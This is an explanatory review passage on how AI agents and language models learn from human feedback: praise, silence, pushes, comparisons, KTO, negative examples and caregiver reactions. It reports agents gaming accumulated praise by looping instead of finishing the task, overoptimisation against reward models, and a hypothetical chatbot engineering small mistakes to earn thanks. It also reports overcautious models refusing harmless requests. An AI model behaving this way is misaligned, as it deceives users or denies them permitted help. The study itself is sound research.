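TAMER also treats the size of a reward as a fixed property of the action, so rewarding a correct action can make the agent stop doing it. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) used many rapid presses of a reward button to train a wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball. They also trained it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. The trainer then pressed the button once, and the robot drove off. The rapid presses had added up, so TAMER predicted a large reward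 for staying still. The single press was a smaller reward, which lowered that prediction below the one for driving forward.

### Judging an action against past behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues also tested whether people's feedback depends on what the agent did before. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. In the first two rounds, each participant saw either a bad dog that walked straight through the green, an alright dog that took a safe detour, or a good dog that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. On a scale from −50 to 50, feedback for the first step of that round averaged +9.8 for the bad dog, −18.3 for the alright dog and −10.8 for the good dog.

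A reward model whose only input is the step can assign it only one score. If the three groups were pooled equally, that score would be about −6, and a bad dog would learn to avoid a step that was an improvement.

MacGlashan and colleagues' own method, COACH, instead interprets feedback as an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

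Q is the value of taking action a and then behaving as usual, and V is the value of behaving as usual from the start. Suppose a dog can choose between routes worth 0, 5 and 10 points. If it nearly always takes the worst route, V is close to 0, so taking the middle route deserves feedback of about +5. Once it nearly always takes the best route, V is close to 10, and taking the middle route deserves about −5.

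The formula also predicts that praise will fade. If the dog takes the best route half the time and the worst one otherwise, V is 5 and the best route deserves +5. At 90% it deserves only +1, and at 100% it deserves nothing. COACH copes with this because it uses feedback to change the policy directly:

change in θ = α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, α is the step size and f is the feedback. The last term is the direction in which changing θ makes the action more likely. Any positive f, however small, therefore makes the action more likely, and the robot with the ball would have stayed where it was.

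PPO, which developers use in RLHF, also relies on advantages, but there the program computes them by subtracting the expected score from the reward model's score. This works best if the people who trained the reward model judged the answer itself, not how much it improved on the last one.

The dog experiment supports the idea behind COACH more than the exact formula. An alright dog that takes its usual detour has an advantage of about zero, yet it got the worst feedback. Perhaps people were punishing it for failing to improve.

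MacGlashan and colleagues then used COACH to teach the robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew how COACH worked, so the result is more a demonstration than a fair comparison. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to learning from raw pixels in Minecraft. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues found that COACH can behave sub-optimally even when the feedback is the advantage. They proved that a modified version converges for that kind of feedback and two others.

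### Praise that an agent can collect

Several early studies found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, but the trainers might have been getting tired. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, measured the decline in an experiment where people had to respond to every step. A virtual dog improved for four days of game time and then performed perfectly for seven, regardless of what its 41 trainers did. On a scale from −1 to 1, their rewards for correct steps along the way fell by about 0.05 a day. After the seven perfect days, these rewards still averaged around 0.4, although the advantage of a fully learned step is zero.

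The leftover praise is a problem if the agent treats reward as something to accumulate. Ho and colleagues' dog had to walk from the bottom left of this grid to the house without entering the garden:

| Path | Path | House |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Garden | Garden |
| Start | Garden | Garden |

Suppose the trainer gives +1 for each correct step, including a step out of the garden, and −1 for each wrong one. Going up twice and right twice earns 4 points and ends the day. But the dog could go up, up and right, then turn down through the garden and left to the start. This lap earns

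1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 2

and the dog can then walk home for another 4. If the day lasts ten steps, the detour brings its total to 6. If the day never ends, the dog does best by never going home. If each wrong step cost more than 2 points, this lap would no longer pay. But the dog could take a shorter one, from the path square above the start: up, right, down into the central garden square and left, back to where it began. That lap has three rewarded steps and only one wrong one, so the trainer would have to make each wrong step cost more than 3 points, or save the reward for the house.

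TAMER wouldn't get stuck in either loop, because in the square next to the house it would compare +1 for entering the house with −1 for stepping into the garden. It would do worse with a trainer who praises every step onto the path, even a backward one, because forward and backward steps would then earn the same praise.

When Ho and colleagues asked 39 people to judge single steps, 15 mainly praised steps in the right direction and 16 praised any step onto the path. In all, 36 of the 39 gave feedback that made at least one loop of steps rewarding overall. For the longer loops, Ho and colleagues judged this by the participants' own opinions about what a dog would enjoy, such as whether three words of praise make up for two scoldings.

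In a further experiment, 180 people trained virtual dogs that actually learned. Some dogs ran algorithms that maximised reward, while others treated each reaction as evidence about which action the trainer wanted. Both kinds learned to stay on the path, but people could teach only the second kind to go into the house. Simulated trainers who gave rewards mainly for entering the house succeeded with all the reward-maximisers, but human trainers didn't reduce their praise when a dog exploited it. The algorithms that planned ahead learned the task less well than those that learned by trial and error, and people praised the planners slightly more.

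People seem to think about punishment in a similar way. *Punishment*, a study of how people try to influence each other, found that they expect a punishment that sends a message but causes the other person no loss to work as well as one that does cause a loss.

The trainers in these experiments gave accurate signals about individual steps, but the agents added up those signals and learned the wrong behaviour. Standard RLHF avoids this particular problem because it scores each whole response once. The problem could return in a system that added up a user's reactions over a conversation, where a chatbot might earn extra thanks by repeatedly making small mistakes and fixing them.

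### What silence means

TAMER and COACH learn nothing when the trainer doesn't react. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, argued that this wastes information. Silence suggests an error if the trainer usually rewards good behaviour and seldom punishes, but it suggests approval if she mostly punishes.

Their model describes a trainer with three probabilities. She misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after an action she thinks is right with probability μ₊, and stays silent after one she thinks is wrong with probability μ₋. So

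P(silence after a right action) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence after a wrong action) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

A trainer who mostly rewards might misjudge 5% of actions (ε = 0.05), withhold 10% of rewards (μ₊ = 0.1) and withhold 90% of punishments (μ₋ = 0.9). She is then silent after 14% of right actions and 86% of wrong ones, so each silence multiplies the odds of an error by about 6. If μ₊ and μ₋ are swapped, the trainer mostly punishes, and each silence multiplies the odds that the action was right by about 6. For both trainers, an explicit reward multiplies the odds that the action was right by 19, and an explicit punishment multiplies the odds that it was wrong by 19. By comparison, a caregiver's request for clarification multiplied the odds of an error by 1.35.

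An agent doesn't usually know its trainer's habits in advance, but it can infer them. Once explicit feedback has shown which action is right in some situations, the agent can check whether the trainer's silence in those situations tended to follow right actions or wrong ones. Loftin and colleagues tested this with simulated trainers on a grid with 192 possible tasks. The table shows the average number of steps the agent needed to identify the task.

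| What the agent assumed about silence | Trainer mostly rewards | Trainer mostly punishes |
|---|---|---|
| The correct meaning | 65 | 51 |
| Nothing at first, then inferred the meaning | 69 | 76 |
| That it means nothing | 153 | 191 |
| The opposite meaning | Usually failed | Usually failed |

The simulated trainers behaved as the algorithms assumed, so Loftin and colleagues also recruited people to teach a virtual dog to chase away rats. An algorithm that treated feedback as evidence but ignored silence learned the whole task in 53% of sessions. Two algorithms that averaged the feedback as numerical rewards learned it in 17% and 19%. A second study had a larger share of experienced dog trainers, who tend to reward more than they punish. The first algorithm's success rate there was 23%, compared with 50% for a version that inferred the meaning of silence.

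Trainers mostly rewarded in 125 of the 227 sessions in these two studies, used both reward and punishment in 93, and mostly punished in only 6. A larger group recruited online usually used both. The experiments with people therefore provide little evidence about trainers who give feedback only to complain. Many silent users of a product might behave this way, if they are paying attention.

A trainer's habits can also change during training. One participant ignored mistakes throughout, but rewarded every correct move at first and only some of them later. Her silence was therefore strong evidence of an error at the beginning and much weaker evidence by the end. Since trainers tend to praise less as an agent improves, an agent that learns early to treat silence as a sign of error may later treat its correct moves as errors.

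### Feedback as a choice among alternatives

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one formula for all these reactions. It treats whatever a person does as a noisy choice among the things she could have done:

P(c) = e^(k·r(c)) / Σ e^(k·r(c′))

Here c is the option she chose, r(c) is the reward of the behaviour it leads to, and the sum covers all her options. The number k measures how reliably she picks the better options. With two options and k = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The robot gives more weight to possible rewards that make her choice likely.

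An annotator who compares two answers sees both options on the screen. For other kinds of feedback, the robot's designer has to work out what the person's options were. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it continue, so the robot should infer that stopping was better than whatever it was about to do. For punishment, Jeon and colleagues suggest that the alternative is what the trainer expected the robot to do, which could explain why people scolded the dog whose behavior was alright.

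The same reasoning applies when a person pushes a robot's arm. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argued that a push contains information about how the robot should do its task. Robots had traditionally treated pushes as disturbances and returned to their original movement afterwards. In Jeon and colleagues' version, the robot turns the push into a complete movement by bending its planned path smoothly through the new point. It then looks for rewards that would make this path better than the paths other pushes would have produced.

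Suppose an arm is carrying a mug across a table, and a woman next to it can lift it 10 cm, press it down 10 cm or leave it alone. The robot considers two possibilities: either every 10 cm of height is worth one point to her, or she doesn't care about height. With k = 1, the formula gives these probabilities:

| What she does | If higher is better | If height doesn't matter |
|---|---|---|
| Lifts the arm | 67% | 33% |
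| Leaves it alone | 24% | 33% |
| Presses it down | 9% | 33% |

A lift favours "higher is better" by 2 to 1. Leaving the arm alone favours "height doesn't matter" by about 1.4 to 1.

But if the arm is too heavy for her to lift, she can only press it down or leave it alone. She will leave it alone 73% of the time if she wants it higher and 50% of the time if she doesn't care, so leaving it alone is evidence that she wants it higher. A robot that wrongly assumes she could have lifted the arm draws the opposite conclusion. If it treats ten untouched trips as independent evidence, it will favour the wrong answer by about 22 to 1. A chatbot user who accepts a poor answer because she can't imagine a better one is in much the same position.

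Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot is wrong about the options a person chose from. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice a cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. In simulations on small grids, wrong assumptions about the options usually made no difference to how well the robot behaved. The worst failures came when the robot wrongly assumed the person had the best option and also overlooked some of the options she did have. In extreme cases, the robot took the person's choice to be the best available when it was the worst, and learned the reverse of what she wanted.

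A push can mislead a robot even if the robot gets the options right. People push imprecisely, so someone who lifts the arm may also tilt the mug, and the robot may learn that she wants it tilted. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) designed their method in *Physical Interaction as Communication* to reduce such unintended learning. They reported that robots that learned from pushes did their tasks better and satisfied people more. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) interprets several pushes together instead of one at a time, which should also help when a single push is ambiguous.

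The explanations the robot considers may also leave out the person's real reason for a correction. She might lift the arm only to keep the mug away from her laptop, while the robot's explanations involve only height. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, point out that keeping track of uncertainty doesn't solve this, because the robot only compares its explanations with each other and doesn't check whether any of them is correct.

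Still, a push gives the robot more information than a punishment does, because it provides an improved version of the robot's motion to compare with the original, much as a user's edit does for a chatbot's draft.

### Reactions people don't choose to give

People also react with their faces, which takes no effort. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recorded people's faces as they watched an agent do a task imperfectly, and trained a neural network to link their reactions to how well the agent was doing. Using recorded reactions, the network could rank events in the task from best to worst. It could also use live reactions to improve the agent's behaviour, and could evaluate how a robot handled objects in a task the network hadn't been trained on.

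The transfer to a second task suggests that the network learned something general about faces. But as with comparisons between answers, a ranking of events doesn't tell an agent which of them were unacceptable. These participants were also watching the agent closely. Someone who glances at a robot while cooking may frown at the soup, and the robot would have to infer that the frown wasn't a reaction to its own behavior.

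## What experiments on reward models show about few and negative labels

The trainers in the previous section watched their agents constantly, which is impractical when an agent needs thousands of hours of practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used a reward model in place of constant human supervision. They trained agents on fairly complex tasks while people judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

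### A backflip from 900 comparisons

One of those agents was a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips. The researchers watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, rather than writing a program to score backflips. A reward model learned to predict their choices using the Bradley–Terry formula, while the robot practised to raise its scores from the model and produced new clips. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and flip again.

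The number of comparisons needed depends on the task. On eight standard robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true score. Atari games took 5,500, and even then the agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. With fewer comparisons, an agent can learn only part of a task. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) describes a test in which an agent trained by the same method on 350 comparisons managed only one backflip.

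The timing of the comparisons also matters. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting them all at the start, using a program in place of people. As the agent improved, it began to behave in ways that the comparisons didn't cover. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless volleys that repeated the same moves. An untrained player loses nearly every point, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and very few won.

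### How many labels newer reward models need

Collecting enough human labels for these experiments would cost too much, so researchers often use a large reward model in place of people. They treat its scores as the true quality, have it label which of two answers is better, and train a smaller reward model on those labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reward models of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but training on the same ones four times didn't.

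Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with newer models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They used each reward model to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to new questions, and recorded the highest true quality it reached. This peak rose in a straight line with

√(ln M)

where M is the number of comparisons. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to about 10,000 improves the answers as much as going from 10,000 to 300,000. The next improvement of that size would take about 15 million. (A plain logarithm fits almost as well and would put it at about 7 million.)

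The growth is slow because outstanding answers are rare. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 random answers is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10,000 is only about 3.9 above. Each comparison covers at most two new answers, so a developer has to pay for many comparisons of mediocre answers to learn about a few excellent ones.

The pattern persisted when Aouad and colleagues randomly reversed a third of the labels. This is encouraging for learning from noisy reactions, but the experiment didn't include systematic errors, such as those made by users who can't see a mistake.

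Developers can also get more out of each comparison by taking into account how strong the preference is. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a method that estimates this strength from how far annotators agree. It matched standard training with about 30% fewer pairs. Measuring agreement takes more than one opinion per pair, though, so fewer pairs may not mean less work.

We can infer little from these results about outputs unlike the training data, because Aouad and colleagues tested their reward models on new questions of the same kinds. *RewardBench 2*, a 2025 benchmark with new prompts, gives a rough indication. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on its predecessor, though part of that drop comes from the format, since most questions have one good answer among four instead of one among two. A more direct test is to push a policy away from familiar outputs and see how its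 quality changes.

### Pushing too far against a learned reward

When developers train a policy against a reward model, the true quality of its answers usually rises at first. If they keep going, it can fall again while the reward model's score continues to climb. This is called overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues measured it by having a reward model pick the highest-scoring of n answers, for larger and larger n. The gain in true quality followed the curve

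gain = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The number α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β how fast the reward model's mistakes catch up.

With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, gives d = 3.16 and a gain of only 0.66. The highest-scoring of 150 answers is probably good, but with 60,000 there is a greater chance that an answer scores highest because the reward model overrates it.

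The same thing happens to the chatbot with concealed errors in the earlier calculation about complaints. With a stronger penalty for drifting than the two shown there (β = 2 in that formula), its share of correct answers rises from 50% to 53% before it starts to decline.

Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments. More comparisons gave better true scores and less overoptimisation. The penalty for drifting from the starting model had the same effect as stopping the training sooner, since it didn't improve the quality reached at a given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result might depend on their settings.

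The theory in Aouad and colleagues' paper suggests that the distance a policy can safely diverge from its starting point grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify adding only about 2.3 to the allowed divergence. A developer with few labels should therefore keep the policy close to where it started, which also limits how thoroughly it can unlearn an error.

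Methods that skip the reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. But an imperfect reward doesn't always lead to a rise and a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount still ranks them perfectly. Errors do harm when they favour particular answers, because training then produces more of those answers.

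### Learning from single marks and wrong answers

Comparisons are an awkward format for everyday reactions, since a user who complains has usually seen only one answer. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, developed a method that needs only a good or bad mark for each answer. For an answer y, it tracks

r = ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

which is how far training has raised the answer's probability above its starting value. It compares r with a reference point, z₀, which estimates how far the policy has drifted overall. Training pushes r above z₀ for good answers and below it for bad ones. The reference point does the job of the zero that the Bradley–Terry formula lacks, so a single answer can count as bad without a rival.

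In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO. It still beat DPO on one model after the researchers removed 90% of the good examples, leaving one for every ten bad ones. This result is encouraging for products whose users speak up mostly to complain. The few good examples still mattered, though, because the researchers weighted each about 13 times as heavily as a bad one. The labels also came mainly from splitting up comparisons and labeling the loser bad, so the bad labels weren't spontaneous complaints.

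KTO also updates the model little on extreme examples. The size of the update is proportional to σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), where t is the scaled distance between r and z₀, so at t = 4 it is only 7% of its maximum. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that this protects the model from mislabelled answers but can also prevent it from learning from hard examples that it needs.

A model can learn a lot from bad examples. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) trained one copy of a language model on correct answers to school science questions and another on wrong ones. To answer a new multiple-choice question, they chose the option to which the first copy gave a high probability and the second a low one. Doubling the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128 raised accuracy by nearly 15 points, whereas doubling the number of correct ones typically added less than one. The pair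 of models reached 81% accuracy, compared with 66% for the copy trained on correct answers alone.

The model learned the most from plausible wrong answers. For a question about which substance is a compound, "salt water" was a more useful wrong answer than "is playing the piano", although even unrelated answers helped. A few hundred wrong answers can't contain the science needed for the test, so Hamdan and Yuret concluded that the model already knew the science and learned to tell correct answers from ones that merely sound right. It may also have learned how test writers compose wrong options. Either way, the experiment measured how well a model chooses between given answers, while a chatbot has to produce its own.

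In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested models that write their own answers. A mathematics model attempted each of 7,500 problems eight times, and a program checked the results. One version of the training used only the failed solutions and made each one less likely. The table shows how the models did on new problems.

| Training | Solved at the first attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
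|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Only against wrong solutions | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Only towards correct solutions | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Both, using PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% |

Rewarding only correct solutions made the model repeat those it had already found and lose some of its variety. Penalizing only wrong solutions preserved that variety, but performance declined after hundreds of steps. Also rewarding correct solutions, at a tenth of the weight, prevented the decline and matched PPO on the first attempt.

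Some of the gain may depend little on the labels. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues found that the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved at mathematics even when they rewarded its answers at random. Zhu and colleagues worked mostly with Qwen models, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

A single label for a whole solution is also imprecise, because most wrong solutions contain good steps. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) found that a model improved greatly by imitating solutions with wrong final answers, though 5–10% less than by imitating correct ones. Penalizing the whole solution therefore discourages useful reasoning along with the mistake, which is the credit assignment problem again.

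### Where the probability goes

When training makes an answer less likely because a user complained about it, other answers must become more likely, and the complaint doesn't determine which. Suppose a chatbot names Sydney as the capital of Australia 50% of the time, Melbourne 30% and Canberra, the correct answer, 20%. A user correctly replies that it isn't Sydney, but this gives no reason to prefer Canberra to Melbourne.

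Under the rule that Zhu and colleagues derived, the internal score of each other answer rises in proportion to its current probability:

Sydney: −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25

Melbourne: +0.5 × 0.3 = +0.15

Canberra: +0.5 × 0.2 = +0.10

With a large step size of 4, these changes become −1, +0.6 and +0.4. The update then multiplies each probability by e raised to its change and rescales the results to add up to one. The last column shows the effect of a second complaint, this time about Melbourne.

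| Answer | At first | After "not Sydney" | After "not Melbourne" as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 50% | 18% | 26% |
| Melbourne | 30% | 53% | 20% |
| Canberra | 20% | 29% | 54% |

The first complaint makes the chatbot right more often, but most of the probability that Sydney loses goes to Melbourne. The second makes Canberra the most likely answer but also returns some probability to Sydney. A program that checks against the correct answer would keep rejecting both cities until only Canberra was left. A user who knows only that the capital isn't Sydney would accept Melbourne and stop correcting the chatbot. So success in mathematics, where a program checks every attempt, doesn't guarantee success with occasional complaints.

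Naming a better answer along with the bad one, as DPO does, doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will give the better answer more often. DPO's training loss improves whenever the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. If the preferred answer falls from 20% to 10% and the rejected one from 10% to 1%, the ratio between them rises from 2 to 10, but the chatbot now gives some other answer 89% of the time, up from 70%.

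Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and show that probability can shift from the preferred answer to its opposite. They trained small models on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When one model learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to a low of 1%, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most.

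The cause lies in how language models represent words. Each word has a list of numbers, and its score depends on how well that list lines up with the model's internal state. Training moves the state in the direction of the preferred word minus the rejected one. In a made-up version with two numbers per word, the first for agreement and the second for how mild the word is, "No" might be (−2, 1), "Never" (−3, −1) and "Yes" (2, 1). The direction is then (−2, 1) − (−3, −1) = (1, 2), and the scores change by

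No: (−2 × 1) + (1 × 2) = 0

Never: (−3 × 1) + (−1 × 2) = −5

Yes: (2 × 1) + (1 × 2) = 4

"No" is less negative than "Never", so the training pushes towards agreement, and "Yes" lies further that way. (Real training also adjusts the words' own numbers, which gives "No" some help.)

The same thing happened with safety training. Razin and colleagues had two models write pairs of replies to harmful requests, then used DPO to train them to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the requests, both replies were already refusals, so the training mostly taught the models to prefer one refusal to another. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose replies differed most in the model's internal representation made the models refuse more often than before training.

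This appears to conflict with Hamdan and Yuret's finding that models learn the most from near misses. But their model only had to tell given answers apart, and pairs of similar answers are ideal for that. Such pairs are riskier when training changes what the model says, because most of what the two answers have in common is good. A user's small edit to a draft produces such a pair, and so does a parent's "he fell?" after a child's "he falled". A separate reward model gives some protection, because PPO uses it to score the answers that the policy actually produces. If the policy starts to answer "Yes", the reward model can give that answer a low score, as long as it recognises that the answer is wrong.

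### Refusing too much

Safety training can also generalize too broadly. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2024), Bianchi and colleagues added harmful requests with suitable refusals to 20,000 ordinary training examples. A few hundred of these refusal examples made the models much safer with little effect on their general abilities, but adding more made them increasingly refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

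*XSTest* (2024), by Röttger and colleagues, measures this with 250 harmless prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). Llama 2, with its original safety instructions, fully refused 38% of them. A larger benchmark, *OR-Bench* (2024), found that models that refused more harmful requests generally also refused more harmless ones. These models are several generations old, so the figures illustrate the mechanism better than they describe current chatbots.

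A model that refuses a harmless question about Python because it contains the word "kill" is extending a good rule to a case where it doesn't apply, like a child who says "mouses". Every "mice" the child hears is evidence against the error, but a model trained only on harmful requests and refusals gets no example of someone answering the Python question. Developers can supply that evidence by adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers.

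The two rules also differ in how often they are right. Adding -s works for most English nouns, so a child who overuses it is still usually correct. Most requests to a chatbot are harmless, so a refusal rule that is slightly too broad can affect more good requests than bad ones. If 1% of requests are harmful and a chatbot refuses all of them along with 2% of the rest, about two-thirds of its refusals are mistakes. A mistaken refusal is also worse for the listener than a mistaken plural, since people understand "mouses" but get nothing from a refusal.

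Nichols and Gaus found that people who learn a few prohibitions tend to assume that everything else is allowed. The overcautious models behaved more as if the prohibition covered anything that looked similar to the forbidden act. One likely reason for the difference is that people usually have some idea of why a rule exists. Someone who knows why poisoning is forbidden would not apply the rule to a computer process.

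### Comparing kinds of feedback

Comparisons became the standard format partly because people find them easier to give than scores. Christiano and colleagues found that predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting scores on their robot tasks, where reward sizes varied a lot. On Atari games, neither was consistently better.

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, using simulated feedback in ten environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. They trained reward models on six kinds of feedback, with 10,000 items of each. Four kinds were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations. The other two were descriptive. One scored a whole group of similar situations and actions at once, and the other compared such groups. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons across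 the environments. The descriptive kinds generally did best, but demonstrations did better on a swimming task.

When Metz and colleagues added noise, it harmed ratings and comparisons more than descriptions. A moderate amount of noise sometimes improved the agents that learned from corrections. A reward model's agreement with the true reward predicted the agent's performance poorly. On one humanoid task, agents performed nearly as well as experts with reward models that agreed only weakly with the true reward. On another task, agents performed poorly despite high agreement.

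The experiment held the number of items equal, but not the human effort. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so 10,000 comparisons would take one person about 8 to 14 hours. If a correction took 30 seconds, 10,000 of them would take 83 hours. The simulated corrections were also unrealistically good, because they came from expert agents and the researchers discarded any that didn't improve on the original. Corrections from tired or unskilled people would be less useful.

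*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), by contrast, proves that comparisons can narrow down the possible rewards further than corrections or demonstrations can. A correction only relates two attempts from the same starting point, while a comparison can relate any two. But the proof is about everything each kind of feedback could reveal, and a person giving feedback for an hour will provide only a tiny part of that.

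The best use of that hour also depends on whether labels or outputs are scarcer. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends having people choose the best of many outputs when human labels are scarce, because each choice then carries more information. The paper says a knockout tournament needs at most log₂ N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds. Finding the best of eight answers takes three rounds and seven comparisons, so the method saves effort only when people can spot the best output at a glance, as they often can with images but seldom with eight long answers.

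## What happens when small language models are trained on parents' reactions

A parent who says "what?" is only trying to follow the conversation, whereas most of the feedback in the previous section came from people or programs that were trying to judge an output. In *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*, Nikolaus and Fourtassi trained a reward model on such reactions and used it to train a small language model that had learned English from speech to children. This let them give the reactions to only one of two otherwise identical models and compare the language each produced, which nobody can do with children.

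### Training on "what?"

In the first of three training steps, a small model built like OpenAI's GPT-2 learns to predict the next word in 0.1, 1 or 10 million words of speech to children. Liu and colleagues, who later reused the method, left out everything the children said, so the examples their model started from were almost all correct. The model had two layers, compared with twelve in the smallest GPT-2, and a vocabulary of at most 5,000 words.

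In the second step, a reward model learns to predict from a child's utterance whether the parent will ask for clarification. It should learn, for example, that "need some milk" is more likely than "I need some milk" to get a "hm?".

The third step uses PPO. In Liu and colleagues' version, the language model completes a real sentence from its first word or two, and the reward model scores the result. Training runs for up to 6,000 rounds of 1,024 utterances, or about six million in all. Utterances that are very short, or that haven't ended after about 20 words, get a fixed penalty. Without the penalty for short utterances, the model could probably avoid confusing anyone by always saying "yes".

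This procedure removes most of the noise that Marcus worried about, because the reward model averages over many reactions. The language model gets a score that reflects how parents usually react to that kind of utterance.

Nikolaus and Fourtassi found that models trained this way produced more grammatical utterances than models that learned only from speech. But they did no better on minimal-pair tests, which check whether a model gives a correct sentence a higher probability than an almost identical incorrect one. Fourtassi gives the example of "The dogs in the park are jumping" and "The dog in the park are jumping". The usual tests of this kind are BLiMP and Zorro, a version of BLiMP limited to words found in conversations with children.

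Liu and colleagues trained an artificial reward model on sentences from BLiMP and Zorro, labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The language models it rewarded improved both on those tests and in the sentences they generated. Because the reward model was trained on sentences from the tests, this doesn't show how well the method generalises, but it does show that PPO can transfer knowledge of grammar from a reward model to a very small language model.

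The artificial reward raised the model's test results even though it, too, reached the model only through the model's own utterances. This makes it less likely that the reward based on parents' reactions did worse simply because the tests contain many sentences a small model would never say. That reward must therefore lack something the artificial one contains, such as information about the errors in the tests.

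### Which reactions help

Clarification requests are only one way parents respond. Liu and colleagues trained separate reward models to predict whether a parent would acknowledge the utterance, reuse its structure, stay on its topic or respond warmly. For each reward and each amount of speech, they repeated the experiment with three random starting points each for the initial training, the PPO training and the generation of utterances.

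They then used a program from Nikolaus and colleagues, who had labelled children's utterances by hand, to check the grammar of up to 10,000 utterances from each run. The table shows the estimated change, in percentage points, in the probability that an utterance is grammatical, compared with a model that got no feedback. The estimates adjust for utterance length and made-up words.

| What the reward model favours | After 1 million words of speech | After 10 million words |
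|---|---|---|
| The parent reuses the child's sentence structure | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| The parent doesn't ask for clarification | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| The parent acknowledges the utterance | +1.7 (not significant) | +1.7 (not significant) |
| The parent responds warmly | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| The parent stays on topic | −9.2 | −6.1 |

A second measure, using a grammar-correction program, showed largely the same trends. Models trained on only 0.1 million words of speech produced too many non-words for the differences between rewards to be reliable. None of the five rewards consistently improved the minimal-pair results.

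The most helpful reward measures how closely the parent's reply repeats the child's sequence of word classes. Suppose a child says "he a lion" and the parent answers "he is a lion?". The child's sentence contains two pairs of neighbouring classes, pronoun–article and article–noun. The parent's contains three, pronoun–verb, verb–article and article–noun. They share one pair, article–noun, and dividing by three, the larger number of pairs, gives a score of 1/3. If the child had said "he is a lion" and the parent had repeated it, the score would have been 1, so leaving out "is" lowers the reward by two-thirds.

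The same formula misses other mistakes completely. "He falled" and "he fell?" both consist of a pronoun and a verb, so the child gets full marks for "falled". (It also misses some of the similarity it is meant to capture. Liu and colleagues illustrate the idea with "I eat" and "Mommy eats too", but "Mommy" is a noun and "I" is a pronoun, so this pair scores zero.)

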